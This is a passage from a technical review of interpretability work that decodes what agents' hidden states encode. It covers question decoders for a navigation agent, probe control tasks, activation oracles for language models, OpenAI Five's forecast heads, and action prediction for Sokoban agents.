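To test how hard the questions were, Das and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, which turned the decoder into an attached head that trained the trunk on the correct answers. Accuracy on the shape question rose to 96%. The image therefore contained enough detail, the LSTM could retain it, and the decoder could extract it. The plain agent's accuracy was only 4% because it had no loss that rewarded keeping the information.

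This agent also continued to explore well. However, its reward is only a coarse check on whether the policy stayed the same, since two agents can collect similar rewards along different routes.

Das and colleagues call this agent an upper bound, but SimCore beat it on whether an object was present (72% against 60%) and on one of the two comparison questions (56% against 51%). SimCore also matched it on colours and on counting by colour. They tentatively suggest that the attached agent had to trade off the losses for the different questions against each other and against exploration. This fits its result on whether an object was present, where it did no better than the blind baseline's 63% even though it was trained on the correct answers. That is a reason to treat the "upper bound" as the result of one training run with competing losses. The attached agent did learn to answer the shape question,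 and scored 24 points higher than SimCore on it.

### Guessing, decoder capacity and memorised pairs

The question-only baseline is necessary because a decoder can learn which answers are common. The blind agent scored 70% on a comparison question, so that accuracy alone is not evidence of counting. SimCore's 73% on the same question is a gain of only three points, whereas its 59% on the colour of a nearby object is a gain of fifty.

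The second control tests whether the plain agent's hidden state contains answers that take more computation to extract. Das and colleagues varied the number of steps for which the decoder ran. Accuracy on SimCore's hidden state rose as the steps increased from one to twelve and then fell, while accuracy on the plain agent's stayed at chance throughout. They describe this as varying the decoder's depth, but the steps share the same weights, so the decoder gained computation without gaining parameters. A larger decoder might still have found answers in the plain agent's hidden state. The improvement up to twelve steps also suggests that SimCore's hidden state doesn't contain the answers in a ready-made form, and that the decoder needs several steps of computation to extract them.

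A decoder could also succeed by memorising combinations. If blue tables were common in training, it may have learned a pattern for "blue table" that is unrelated to blue cars or green tables. Das and colleagues left certain colour-shape pairs out of the decoder's training questions, but included each colour and each shape in other pairs. On questions about the missing pairs, the decoder for SimCore did somewhat worse than on its training questions but far better than chance. This shows that the decoder could recombine colours and shapes, but as they acknowledge, it is only circumstantial evidence that the agent's memory stores them separately.

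Das and colleagues also repeated the experiment in DeepMind Lab, without changing any of the training settings. They used a rectangular room with six objects from a set of 20 in nine colours, and asked only for the colour of an object. SimCore again did best, and the plain and contrastive agents scored close together below it. Since the settings weren't tuned to this second environment, the result is fairly good evidence that the ranking isn't specific to the first room, though the size of the gap may be.

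### Control tasks

More generally, a decoder's accuracy can owe as much to its own training as to the agent's. If an agent's memory contained something like a blurred photograph of the room, a powerful decoder could learn to recognise chairs in it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself.

They worked with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags say nothing about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

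$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have scored similarly on meaningless tags. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. A comparison between agents could go wrong in the same way if one agent's hidden state merely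 made objects easier to tell apart.

A control task for question answering assigns each question a fixed random answer. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses such a control for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Probes beat the control by more than 25 points at one position in the model's sequence, but by less than 10 at another, where the model takes its own intermediate visual representations back in as input. For a network that processes long sequences, the random labels should also vary over time as the real ones do. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore swaps whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves the order within each sequence but breaks its connection to the hidden states.

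Das and colleagues did not run a control task, but their held-out pairs partly serve the same purpose. A decoder that had only memorised a table of answers would have failed on these pairs, which were missing from training. The plain agent also serves as a control, since the same decoder, trained the same way, could not produce answers from that agent's hidden state.

### Simple or powerful probes

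Many researchers conclude from results like those of Hewitt and Liang that probes should be simple. A linear probe can find only information that is easily accessible, so its success says more about the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite, that one should always use the most accurate probe available. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which seeing the representation *R* reduces uncertainty about the property *T*. A probe *q* gives a lower bound on it:

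$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and the last term is the probe's average loss. A probe with a lower loss gives a bound closer to the true value.

For example, if all 50 answers to the shape question are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. If a decoder always gives its top answer a probability of 72%, divides the rest equally among the other 49, and is right 72% of the time, its average loss is 2.43 bits, so the hidden state contains at least 3.2 bits about the shape. For a decoder that is right 4% of the time and assigns its probabilities accordingly, the bound is about 0.01 bits. The second figure is only a lower bound, which a stronger decoder could raise, so it does not show that the information is missing.

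Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out that, under this approach, a language model's representation in principle contains everything that was in the sentence, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors. Measuring the amount of information therefore reveals nothing about the model. In principle, the same reasoning applies to an agent's LSTM, where two different histories will rarely lead to identical numbers. A perfect decoder could then recover the colour of every object from the plain agent too. The 4% is best understood as a measure of what this kind of decoder can extract. That is also more useful to know, because the policy head has to extract its information with a small network as well.

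*Pareto Probing* (2020) argues against judging a probe by accuracy or simplicity alone, and recommends reporting the trade-off between them. The disagreement is also smaller in practice than in theory. Pimentel and colleagues propose their own control, which measures how much a representation adds to a simpler one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that this control largely agrees with selectivity when ranking probes for part-of-speech tagging in three languages.

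The right decoder depends on the claim. To argue that an agent's memory lacks some information, one should try the strongest decoder available, because a weak one may miss it. To argue that the agent encodes a fact explicitly, a simple decoder and a control are more convincing, because a powerful decoder can mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex mappings between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables gave near-perfect matches even for networks that could not do the task. Even a simple decoder does not show whether the policy uses the fact. Testing that requires an intervention like those later applied to Sokoban agents.

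### Language models as question decoders

Since 2024, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a language model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained their decoders on more data and more varied data, and tested them on tasks very different from the training tasks. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations along with a question. The researchers rescale each activation and add it to the oracle's own activation at a placeholder position in the prompt, after the oracle's second layer. As in the work of Das and colleagues, training the oracle leaves the target network unchanged, but here the target has already finished training and the answers can be whole sentences.

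An oracle also starts out with a language model's general knowledge, so it may answer a question without using the activations. The 2020 decoder began untrained and could guess only from regularities in the rooms, which the question-only baseline measured. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LatentQA decoders on factual questions, such as the currency of a country named in the input. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1, both methods averaged 64%. With Ministral, the ordinary copy did better, averaging 68% against the decoder's 61%. When the decoder had been trained on facts that the target model lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge.

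This baseline is stricter than the one in the L-shaped room. There the blind agent received no information about the objects, and the experiment tested whether the agent's memory had retained what it saw. A language model's input is already available, so there is little point in recovering it from the activations. A better test uses facts that are absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues took models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing method that used the model's internals.

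*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) handles the problem by splitting the decoder in two. One model turns the activations back into text, and a separate model, which sees only that text, answers the question. A person can then check whether the answer has any basis in the text, although the second model may still add its own knowledge.

Das and colleagues could take their training labels from the simulator, but no such record exists of what a language model's activations mean. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) avoids labels by training a decoder to predict upcoming text from a sparse summary of the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) instead split a model's written reasoning in two and have another model write a question about the second half. The oracle has to answer it from activations in the first half. They argue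 that the original LatentQA questions were often about details that the activations don't readily supply, which would teach an oracle to guess. Replacing only the LatentQA dataset raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance.

Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles still invent details frequently, but sampling several answers helps. On the secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6% for single answers. It rose to 94.3% when they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which were 19.4% of the total. They also found that accuracy on yes/no questions can miss information. One oracle nearly always answered "no" and so scored 50% at detecting flattery, yet it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. Measured by how well this probability ranked the cases, it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The yes/no questions in the L-shaped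 room could have the same weakness, since only the most probable answer counted there.

*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) returns to game-playing agents. It takes the activations from the next-to-last layer of a chess engine, converts them into 32 vectors that a language model can process alongside words, and trains the language model to comment on games, rate puzzles and imitate human players. The engine stays frozen. A second version receives the engine's preferred moves and evaluations as text but no activations. It did consistently worse, and its reward stayed flat on commentary and on judging how interesting a puzzle is. Both versions can look up the board, so the gap is evidence that the activations contain useful information beyond the position and the engine's moves and evaluations.

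## OpenAI Five and its forecasts of the game

Researchers at OpenAI used detached heads to predict what would happen next in OpenAI Five's games of Dota 2, including what the agent would do, whereas the question decoder in the L-shaped room recovered what an agent had already seen. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition in April 2019, the month it beat the world champions, the team OG.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes, Radiant and Dire, start in opposite corners of a square map. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes defended by towers. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero. Five copies of the same network, each with its own LSTM state, controlled the five heroes. The copies could see only the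 parts of the map near their team's units and buildings.

A hero's path towards a tower does not show how far ahead the agent has planned. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent intended to attack the tower or was simply dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They describe their prediction heads in an appendix to the main OpenAI Five paper. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) describes the heads more fully and argues that they reveal planning.

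### The heads and what they forecast

Each head was a small fully connected network that took a hero's LSTM state as input. The table combines the two papers' descriptions.

| Head | What it forecasts | Does its loss train the trunk? |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability | whether the team will win | yes, with a very small weight |
| Net worth rank | the hero's rank in its team, from 1 to 5, by total resources at the end of the game | no |
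| Team objectives | whether this hero will soon help destroy a given enemy building | no |
| Enemy objectives | whether the enemy team will soon destroy a given allied building | no |
| Future location | whether the hero will soon reach a given part of the map | no |
| Future rewards | gold, kills and deaths to come | no |

The win probability head was the only auxiliary prediction head that sent a gradient into the LSTM. The gradient was small, and Berner and colleagues attribute it to "historical reasons". The head was also among the oldest. In a report on a public match, OpenAI (2018) says the team added it in late June 2018 to see what the agent was predicting. A network diagram that OpenAI (2018) released at the same time shows the head as a single layer next to the layers that choose actions.

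Raiman and colleagues say that nothing explicitly trained the hidden state to contain information about future plans. That is true of the tower forecasts, but not strictly of the win forecast, whose gradient reached the LSTM. This gradient may have made little difference, since the agent was rewarded for winning and its value head, which shared the LSTM, was already trained to estimate that reward. Neither paper reports a run without the win forecast's gradient.

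### Labels for events outside the slice

The agent's training system made it hard to label data with future events. The machines that played the games sent data to the optimiser every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the game to end. A 45-minute game produced nearly 80 of these slices, and only the last one contained the result. The fall of a tower a minute later would also be outside the current slice.

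The researchers therefore used bootstrapped labels, which are training targets built from the head's own later prediction when the true outcome is not yet known. Value functions learn in the same way. For win probability, Berner and colleagues gave every step in a slice from time *t*₁ to *t*₂ the same label:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{last slice of the game, and the team wins} \\ 0 & \text{last slice of the game, and the team loses} \\ \hat{y}(t_2) & \text{any earlier slice} \end{cases}$$

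Here *ŷ*(*t*₂) is the head's own forecast at the end of the slice. At first, most labels are little better than guesses. The head learns to forecast the last slice of the game first, because only that slice is labelled with the true result. Its forecasts at the start of that slice then become good labels for the slice before it, so information about the result moves back towards the start of the game.

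Tower attacks needed a different rule because the researchers also wanted to know whether the event would happen soon. Raiman and colleagues call such events milestones. They set *x* to 1 when the milestone occurs and to 0 otherwise, and worked backwards through the slice:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

The label is 1 at the event and shrinks by the factor γ with every step before it. For rewards, such as those for kills, they added the terms instead of taking the larger:

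$$y_t = \gamma\, y_{t+1} + x_t$$

The two rules differ when an event happens more than once. Suppose a hero will make one kill in 30 seconds and another in 60, each worth one point. With the discount factor used here, the milestone rule gives 0.78, based only on the first kill, while the reward rule gives 0.78 + 0.61 = 1.39. The milestone heads were trained with cross-entropy, a loss for probabilities, and the reward heads with squared error.

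Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900. The agent acted 7.5 times a second, so 900 steps last two minutes, which is the horizon that Berner and colleagues give for their building forecasts. The label for an event that is certain to happen depends on how far away it is:

| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
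| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 120 seconds | 900 | 0.37 |

Now suppose that a tower will fall 60 seconds after the start of a slice. The slice ends after 34 seconds, when the tower has 26 seconds left. At that point a perfect head would output 0.81. Discounting this over the 256 steps of the slice multiplies it by 0.75, so the label at the start is 0.61, the same as if the system had waited for the tower to fall. But if the head outputs only 0.40 at the end of the slice, the label at the start is 0.30. The head then trains on a label that is too low, until training on the next slice, where the tower falls, corrects the forecast at the boundary.

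### Why 0.61 does not mean a 61% chance

A milestone forecast mixes how likely an event is with how soon it will come. If *T* is the number of steps until the event, the forecast that minimises the loss is the average label,

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{k} P(T = k)\,\gamma^{k}$$

A forecast of 0.61 could therefore mean that the tower is certain to fall in 60 seconds, that it has a 78% chance of falling in 30 seconds, or that it has a 61% chance of falling immediately. For this reason, Berner and colleagues warn readers not to treat the building forecasts as calibrated probabilities, meaning probabilities that match how often the events happen. A drop in the forecast is also ambiguous, since the event may have become less likely or further away in time.

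The win forecast has no discount, so it can in principle be calibrated. Berner and colleagues say that their method trains the heads "to a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they give no figures for calibration. Any calibration would apply to the games the head trained on, in which the agent played against itself or its past versions. Before the heroes were chosen, the head gave Radiant a 53% or 54% chance of winning, depending on which team picked first. Against the public, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those that the humans abandoned. The forecast, though reasonable for two equally skilled teams, was therefore a very poor estimate for a game against an ordinary human team.

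### Training the heads online or on saved games

A simpler method would be to save complete games, record when each tower fell, and train the decoders on frozen hidden states from earlier in those games. Every label would then be exact. Raiman and colleagues rejected this method because they feared such decoders would generalize poorly and might miss how the agent reconsiders a plan. They also note that the method did not fit a system that trains continuously on short slices of games.

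The agent needed the short slices. Early in the project, the machines played whole games before sending any data, so the data could be hours old when it arrived. Berner and colleagues found that gradients from such data were often useless or harmful. In a later experiment, using data about eight versions behind the current parameters, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning considerably.

But this argument is about training the policy. A detached head does not affect the trunk, so it can train after the policy, at any speed, on games of any length. Raiman and colleagues also had complete games, since they tested their heads on 1,000 of them and used another 4,000 to choose a decision threshold. Their other two worries are plausible, but they did not check them by training a second set of heads on saved games.

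Training the heads online had practical advantages. The heads could learn from the same games as the agent, which had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota by April 2019, according to OpenAI (2019). They also adapted to the hidden state as it changed, so the team could use their forecasts at any point during training. However, saved games would arguably have been better for testing what the hidden state encodes, because they would have provided exact labels and let the researchers compare decoders of different sizes or with different inputs on the same events.

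### Accuracy over the course of training

Raiman and colleagues measured how well the heads forecast the destruction of buildings at different points in training. They used a threshold to turn each continuous forecast into a yes or no, and reported the F1 score and recall, which is the share of real events that the head forecast. They plot the results as curves, with an F1 axis that runs from 0.60 to 0.85.

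The agent's forecasts of its own team's objectives were best around version 10,000, while its forecasts of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. These version numbers match those of Rerun, a second agent that Berner and colleagues trained from scratch in the final environment. Rerun went on to win more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

The early peak came when Rerun was still far from its full strength. On a rating scale where a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games, Rerun reached 210 at version 15,000 and 258 at version 54,000. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254. So most of Rerun's improvement from a moderately good player to a world-class one came without any gain in its forecasts of the team's own attacks.

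Raiman and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two curves. Forecasting an enemy attack may take longer to learn because it requires inferences about opponents who are often out of sight. The targets also differ, since a team objective is about whether one particular hero will take part, while an enemy objective is about whether the building will fall to anyone on the other team. The games may also have become harder to predict as the agents improved, if each version played its own test games, but they do not report whether it did.

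The heads also train alongside the agent, so the head at version 5,000 has had much less training than the head at version 50,000. A rising curve can therefore reflect a better hidden state, a better head, or both. Additional head training doesn't explain the flat curve for team objectives, since the score didn't improve as the head continued to train.

Other parts of the network developed on a different schedule. Raiman and colleagues also compared the vectors that represent game items and abilities in the agent's input. Pairs with similar functions, such as a magic stick and a magic wand, had unrelated vectors at first. Their similarity had risen noticeably by version 5,000 and levelled off around version 30,000. The average similarity across all pairs stayed near 0.03, so the change was specific to pairs with similar functions.

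To measure how far ahead the heads could predict, the researchers recorded the earliest correct forecast of each building's destruction. Later versions gave correct forecasts earlier. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 30 to 90 seconds, although its abstract refers to subgoals "minutes before they are executed". The shorter range is the better guide, but even that may be generous, because the measure uses the earliest success for each event. If a head's output occasionally crosses the threshold by chance, it will sometimes do so long before a tower falls, and the measure will count this as a long-range forecast.

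### The match against OG

Both papers illustrate the forecasts with the two games that OpenAI Five won against OG. In the first game, the win forecast dropped about five minutes in, when the humans killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of the humans' heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and advanced. The win forecast was then 95%, and the game lasted another 20 minutes.

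Berner and colleagues replayed the observations from this game through successive versions of Rerun. At version 5,000 the forecasts already distinguished good situations from bad ones, and the last version's forecasts closely followed OpenAI Five's, even though the two agents came from separate training runs. This is fairly good evidence that the forecasts reflected the state of the game rather than a quirk of one network.

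The building forecasts were separate for each hero. For several buildings in the first game, the forecasts were high for all five heroes, and all five joined the attack. For a few others, the forecasts were low for one or two heroes, and the replay shows those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. Berner and colleagues describe two attacks in detail.

In the first, two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked the outermost tower in the bottom lane, and their forecasts rose. Human heroes then chased them away, and the forecasts fell back to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later, but the forecasts of zero were still correct because the head predicts whether the hero will take part in destroying the tower. The discount can't explain the drop, because the forecast would still have been around 0.78 if the two heroes had been certain to return and finish the tower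 30 seconds later.

In the second attack, all five heroes went after the second tower in the middle lane. Just before the tower fell, a few human-controlled heroes came to defend it. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased them some distance from the tower, and the forecasts for the pursuing heroes dropped.

Raiman and colleagues also describe two longer sequences. In one, starting at 18:12 on the game clock, the heads forecast an attack on the towers in the middle of the map. Some 55 seconds later, the team was about to complete that attack, and the forecasts also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked after another 29 seconds. In the other sequence, the forecast of an attack disappeared when a single enemy hero came to defend. They place this sequence between 24 and 25 minutes into the second game, but Berner and colleagues list that game as only 20:51 long, so the label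 is probably wrong.

The heads for kills and deaths predicted events over shorter periods. The death forecast rose when an enemy closed in on a hero and fell as the hero got away. In one example, it was high for a hero who then narrowly escaped. Raiman and colleagues suggest combining these forecasts with the location forecasts to tell whether a move is offensive or defensive.

All of this evidence is qualitative and comes from episodes that the researchers selected. The episodes show what the forecasts look like when they work and, in a few cases, how they change when an attack fails, but not how often forecasts fell for no good reason or stayed high after the heroes had abandoned an attack.

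### Spectators, teammates and the choice of heroes

OpenAI also used the forecasts outside research. The 2018 match report includes a video in which boxes mark the predicted position of a hero named Sven six seconds later. For the games against OG, red lines connected each hero to the buildings it was predicted to attack within 60 seconds, and green lines led to the places it was predicted to reach. Bars next to the heroes showed predictions of upcoming kills and deaths.

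On the day of its match against OG, OpenAI Five also played a cooperative game alongside humans, although it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. Raiman and colleagues report that the humans received information about the agents' plans during these games, and propose displaying such information as a shared interface for control. Neither they nor OpenAI measured whether the forecasts helped the human players.

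OpenAI also used the win forecast for a more consequential task, choosing heroes. A normal game begins with a draft, in which the two teams take turns picking heroes. OpenAI Five had never trained for this, but it had played with randomly selected teams. At the start of a game, little varies except the heroes on each side, so the win forecast in the first few frames estimates how good the match-up is. In 2018, OpenAI used these early forecasts to build a drafting program within a week, constructing an artificial first frame for each of about 11 million match-ups and searching them for the best picks.

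The final version had 17 heroes, which can form 4,900,896 pairs of teams. Berner and colleagues computed a win forecast *ŵ* for each pair in advance and then worked backwards from the complete line-ups. The value of a partial draft *D* is

$$V(D) = \begin{cases} \hat{w}(D) & \text{all ten heroes chosen} \\ \max_h V(D + h) & \text{the agent's team picks next} \\ \min_h V(D + h) & \text{the opponents pick next} \end{cases}$$

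where *h* is any hero still available. The program picks the hero with the highest value, on the assumption that the opponents will always make the choice that is worst for the agent. In the first game against OG, the humans' first pick raised the forecast from 52.8% to 65.1%. Their second and third picks raised it further. Their last two left it unchanged, which means that by the program's reckoning they were the best choices available.

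The forecasts made after the draft could be compared with only a few results. In the 2018 match, OpenAI Five's forecast chances of winning the three games were 95%, 76.2% and 2.9%. Human observers had considered the first match-up about even. VentureBeat reported that the system broadcast its first-frame forecast to all players in the game's chat. OpenAI Five won the first two games and lost the third, for which the audience had deliberately given it a bad team, though the forecast rose to 17% at one point in that game. All three results went the way of the forecast, which is encouraging, but three games are far too few to test whether the forecasts were calibrated.

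The forecasts also reflected how well the agent played each hero. They rated Sniper highly, as human players do, but rated Earthshaker low because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of that hero's abilities. This is useful when the agent picks its own heroes. It is less suitable for judging the opponents' picks, because the program evaluates a human's Earthshaker as if the human played it as badly as the agent does.

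### Net worth rank and item buying

The net worth head influenced the item-buying script throughout the game, whereas the win head affected play only before the game began. The script followed the human custom of leaving shared items, such as the wards that reveal part of the map, to the heroes expected to end the game with the fewest resources.

The script determined which heroes carried the wards, but the policy controlled where to place them. The policy's observations also included the next item each allied hero was due to buy, which partly revealed the script's choices.

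This arrangement can make a forecast come true. A hero who buys the team's wards has less gold for its own equipment, so it may become weaker and end the game with a lower rank. The head then trains on games that its own output has influenced. Berner and colleagues do not report how accurate the rank forecasts were, but high accuracy would have been hard to interpret, because the script could have made some of the forecasts come true.

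### Did the forecasts reveal plans?

Raiman and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The heads could extract information about the future from the hidden state, but this information may not have been a plan, meaning something the agent had settled on and that guided its actions.

A tower's fall may be predictable from the situation alone. If several heroes are walking towards a damaged tower and its defenders are dead, a spectator can forecast an attack without knowing anyone's intentions. The sequence that begins at 18:12 seems to be an example. By about then, OpenAI Five had killed three of the five human heroes and gathered in the middle lane, so an attack on the middle towers was the obvious next step.

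Neither paper includes a comparison with a predictor that receives the agent's raw observations but no hidden state. Das and colleagues could report how much of their decoder's accuracy came from the question alone, but there is no corresponding figure for how much of a tower forecast came from what was visible on the map.

Other researchers have forecast events in such games without an agent. Katona, Spick and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Die*, trained a network on 7,311 recorded Dota 2 games between professional and semi-professional players. From 287 features of each hero, such as health, position and distance to the others, it predicted which heroes would die within five seconds. It predicted 72.5% of the deaths, and 37.7% of its warnings were correct (an F1 score of about 0.50). That is a good result for an event that occurs in about 1% of the data. Precision dropped sharply as the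 window grew towards 20 seconds. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Events in MOBA Games*, applied the same approach to *Honor of Kings*, a similar game. They trained networks on records of 50,278 games to predict the winner, the next kill, the next death and which team would capture a boss monster.

These results show that a baseline was practical. For OpenAI Five, the baseline would have been a recurrent network given the same observations as the agent and trained on the same labels. We cannot infer from these results how well it would have performed on OpenAI Five's games, because towers fall more slowly than heroes die, the players were human, and Katona and colleagues used the complete state of the game, including heroes that one team could not see.

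The LSTM computes its hidden state from past observations, which include the agent's previous actions, so the state can't contain information about the future that is absent from those observations. A sufficiently large and well-trained predictor given the same observations could in principle match any forecast made from the hidden state. If a small head did much better on the hidden state than on the observations, this would show that the agent had already done some of the computation needed for the forecast. That computation might be a plan, but it might also be an assessment of the situation.

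The reward gives the agent a reason to make such an assessment. Every hero on the team earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points for each enemy tower that fell and lost as much for each of the team's own. The value head had to estimate these rewards over a discount horizon that reached 14 minutes late in training, and its gradient flowed into the LSTM. The hidden state therefore had to encode something about which towers would fall, whether or not the policy used that information to choose its actions. In the L-shaped room, by contrast, the reward did not depend on the colours and shapes that the decoder had to recover.

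The reward for partial damage also makes the opportunistic explanation harder to dismiss, because the agent earned two-thirds of the points for a building gradually, as the building lost health. An agent that simply moved towards the nearest source of points would often head for a tower, attack it, and turn away when stronger enemies approached. Forecasts based on its hidden state would rise and fall much as they did in the match against OG.

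The best evidence for plans is probably that the forecasts differed between heroes. All five heroes received nearly the same observations, yet the heads often correctly identified which of them would join an attack. The heroes' positions and current tasks could also explain this, so the missing baseline matters here too.

Later work on language models has included more of these checks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to predict a model's next several moves in a grid and compared them with guessing among four directions. After the model had reasoned about its move, the best probe predicted the next move with 66.5% accuracy. The best accuracy for five moves in a row was 7.3%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. If the decoder were working out the route by itself, larger decoders should have done better, but they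 did not consistently do so. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that accuracy at predicting later words in a model's written reasoning generally declined with distance, and that longer foresight was limited to tasks with a regular structure.

Those horizons are much shorter than the 450 actions in a minute of Dota, but the targets are not comparable. An exact sequence of moves is hard to predict even when the destination is obvious, whereas a head can forecast a tower attack without predicting most of the steps that lead to it. A better baseline would rule out some explanations for the OpenAI Five results, but testing whether the agent acts on a plan requires intervening on its hidden state, as researchers later tried with Sokoban agents.

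## Sokoban agents and the test of whether a decoded plan is used

OpenAI Five's forecasts did not show whether the hidden state held information that the observations lacked, or whether the agent acted on what the heads decoded. Researchers have since tested both on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle small enough to check square by square. A probe's success shows only that information can be decoded, so researchers also compare probes with baselines given only the observation, and edit the hidden state to see whether the agent's behavior changes.

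### Sokoban and the DRC agent

A Sokoban agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid that contains some walls, and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it, and it can't pull. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so a single move can make a level unsolvable. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 more when all four are on targets, and it loses 0.01 points at every step. Unlike the maze agents and OpenAI Five, it always sees the whole board.

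Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent in 2019. It learns from reward by an actor-critic method, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. Its trunk is a stack of ConvLSTMs, recurrent layers whose memory has the same grid shape as the board. The main agent in this section has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square. The stack runs three times on the same observation before the agent moves, and each run is called a tick. At each tick, information spreads between neighboring squares, and a pooled summary carries some of it across the whole board.

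DRC agents solve more of the difficult levels if the experimenter makes them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives them extra ticks. This looks like planning, but learned rules of thumb might also work better with more time.

### Predicting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four agents in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Two agents plan explicitly, one behaves as if it plans, and one shows no sign of planning.

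| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | searches a learned model of the game with a fixed algorithm | the line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | learns for itself how to use a model of the game | every simulated line of play, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | runs its recurrent layers for several ticks | the hidden state at every tick |
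| IMPALA | computes its policy in one pass through a convolutional network | the output of the last convolutional block |

They trained each agent for 25 million steps and froze it. They then recorded up to 50,000 further steps and trained separate networks to predict what the agent would do. No gradient reached the agents, so the policies stayed exactly as they were. The first target was the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The second was an event. The researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps:

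$$P\left(\bigcup_{k=1}^{5} \{g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1\} \;\middle|\; S_t, A_t\right)$$

Here *g* is 1 when the agent is on the blue square, and *S* and *A* are the states and actions. This target is an ordinary probability, unlike OpenAI Five's tower forecasts.

Every predictor received the current board and action, and the baseline received nothing else. Adding the agent's plan raised the accuracy of predicting MuZero's future actions from 40% to 87%, and the gain for Thinker was similar. These plans already consist of future moves, which the agents usually follow, so the predictor has little to decode. MuZero's plans still don't match its actions perfectly, because it searches again at every step and may select a different move.

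The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved action prediction but did not improve event prediction. Chung and colleagues suggest that the hidden state may contain a plan, or may simply describe the board in a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from. IMPALA shows no planning-like behavior, so its improvement gives some support to the second explanation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the hidden state adds something to the observation, at least for a predictor of this kind with this much data, but it does not establish that DRC's hidden state contains a plan.

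Event prediction may have failed because the blue square, like the colours in the L-shaped room, did not affect the reward, so the agents had little reason to represent it. When the researchers also gave the predictor the output of IMPALA's earlier blocks, event prediction improved slightly, probably because those blocks still encoded the blue square.

### Running the agent in a simulated game

Chung and colleagues also tried predicting behavior without decoding the hidden state. They trained a world model, a network that predicts the next board from the current board and an action, and ran the frozen DRC and IMPALA policies inside it for five steps. They gave the simulated moves and boards to the predictor. When the world model was good, the resulting predictions of both actions and events were more accurate than those made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because an agent behaves almost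 the same way in an accurate simulation as in the real game.

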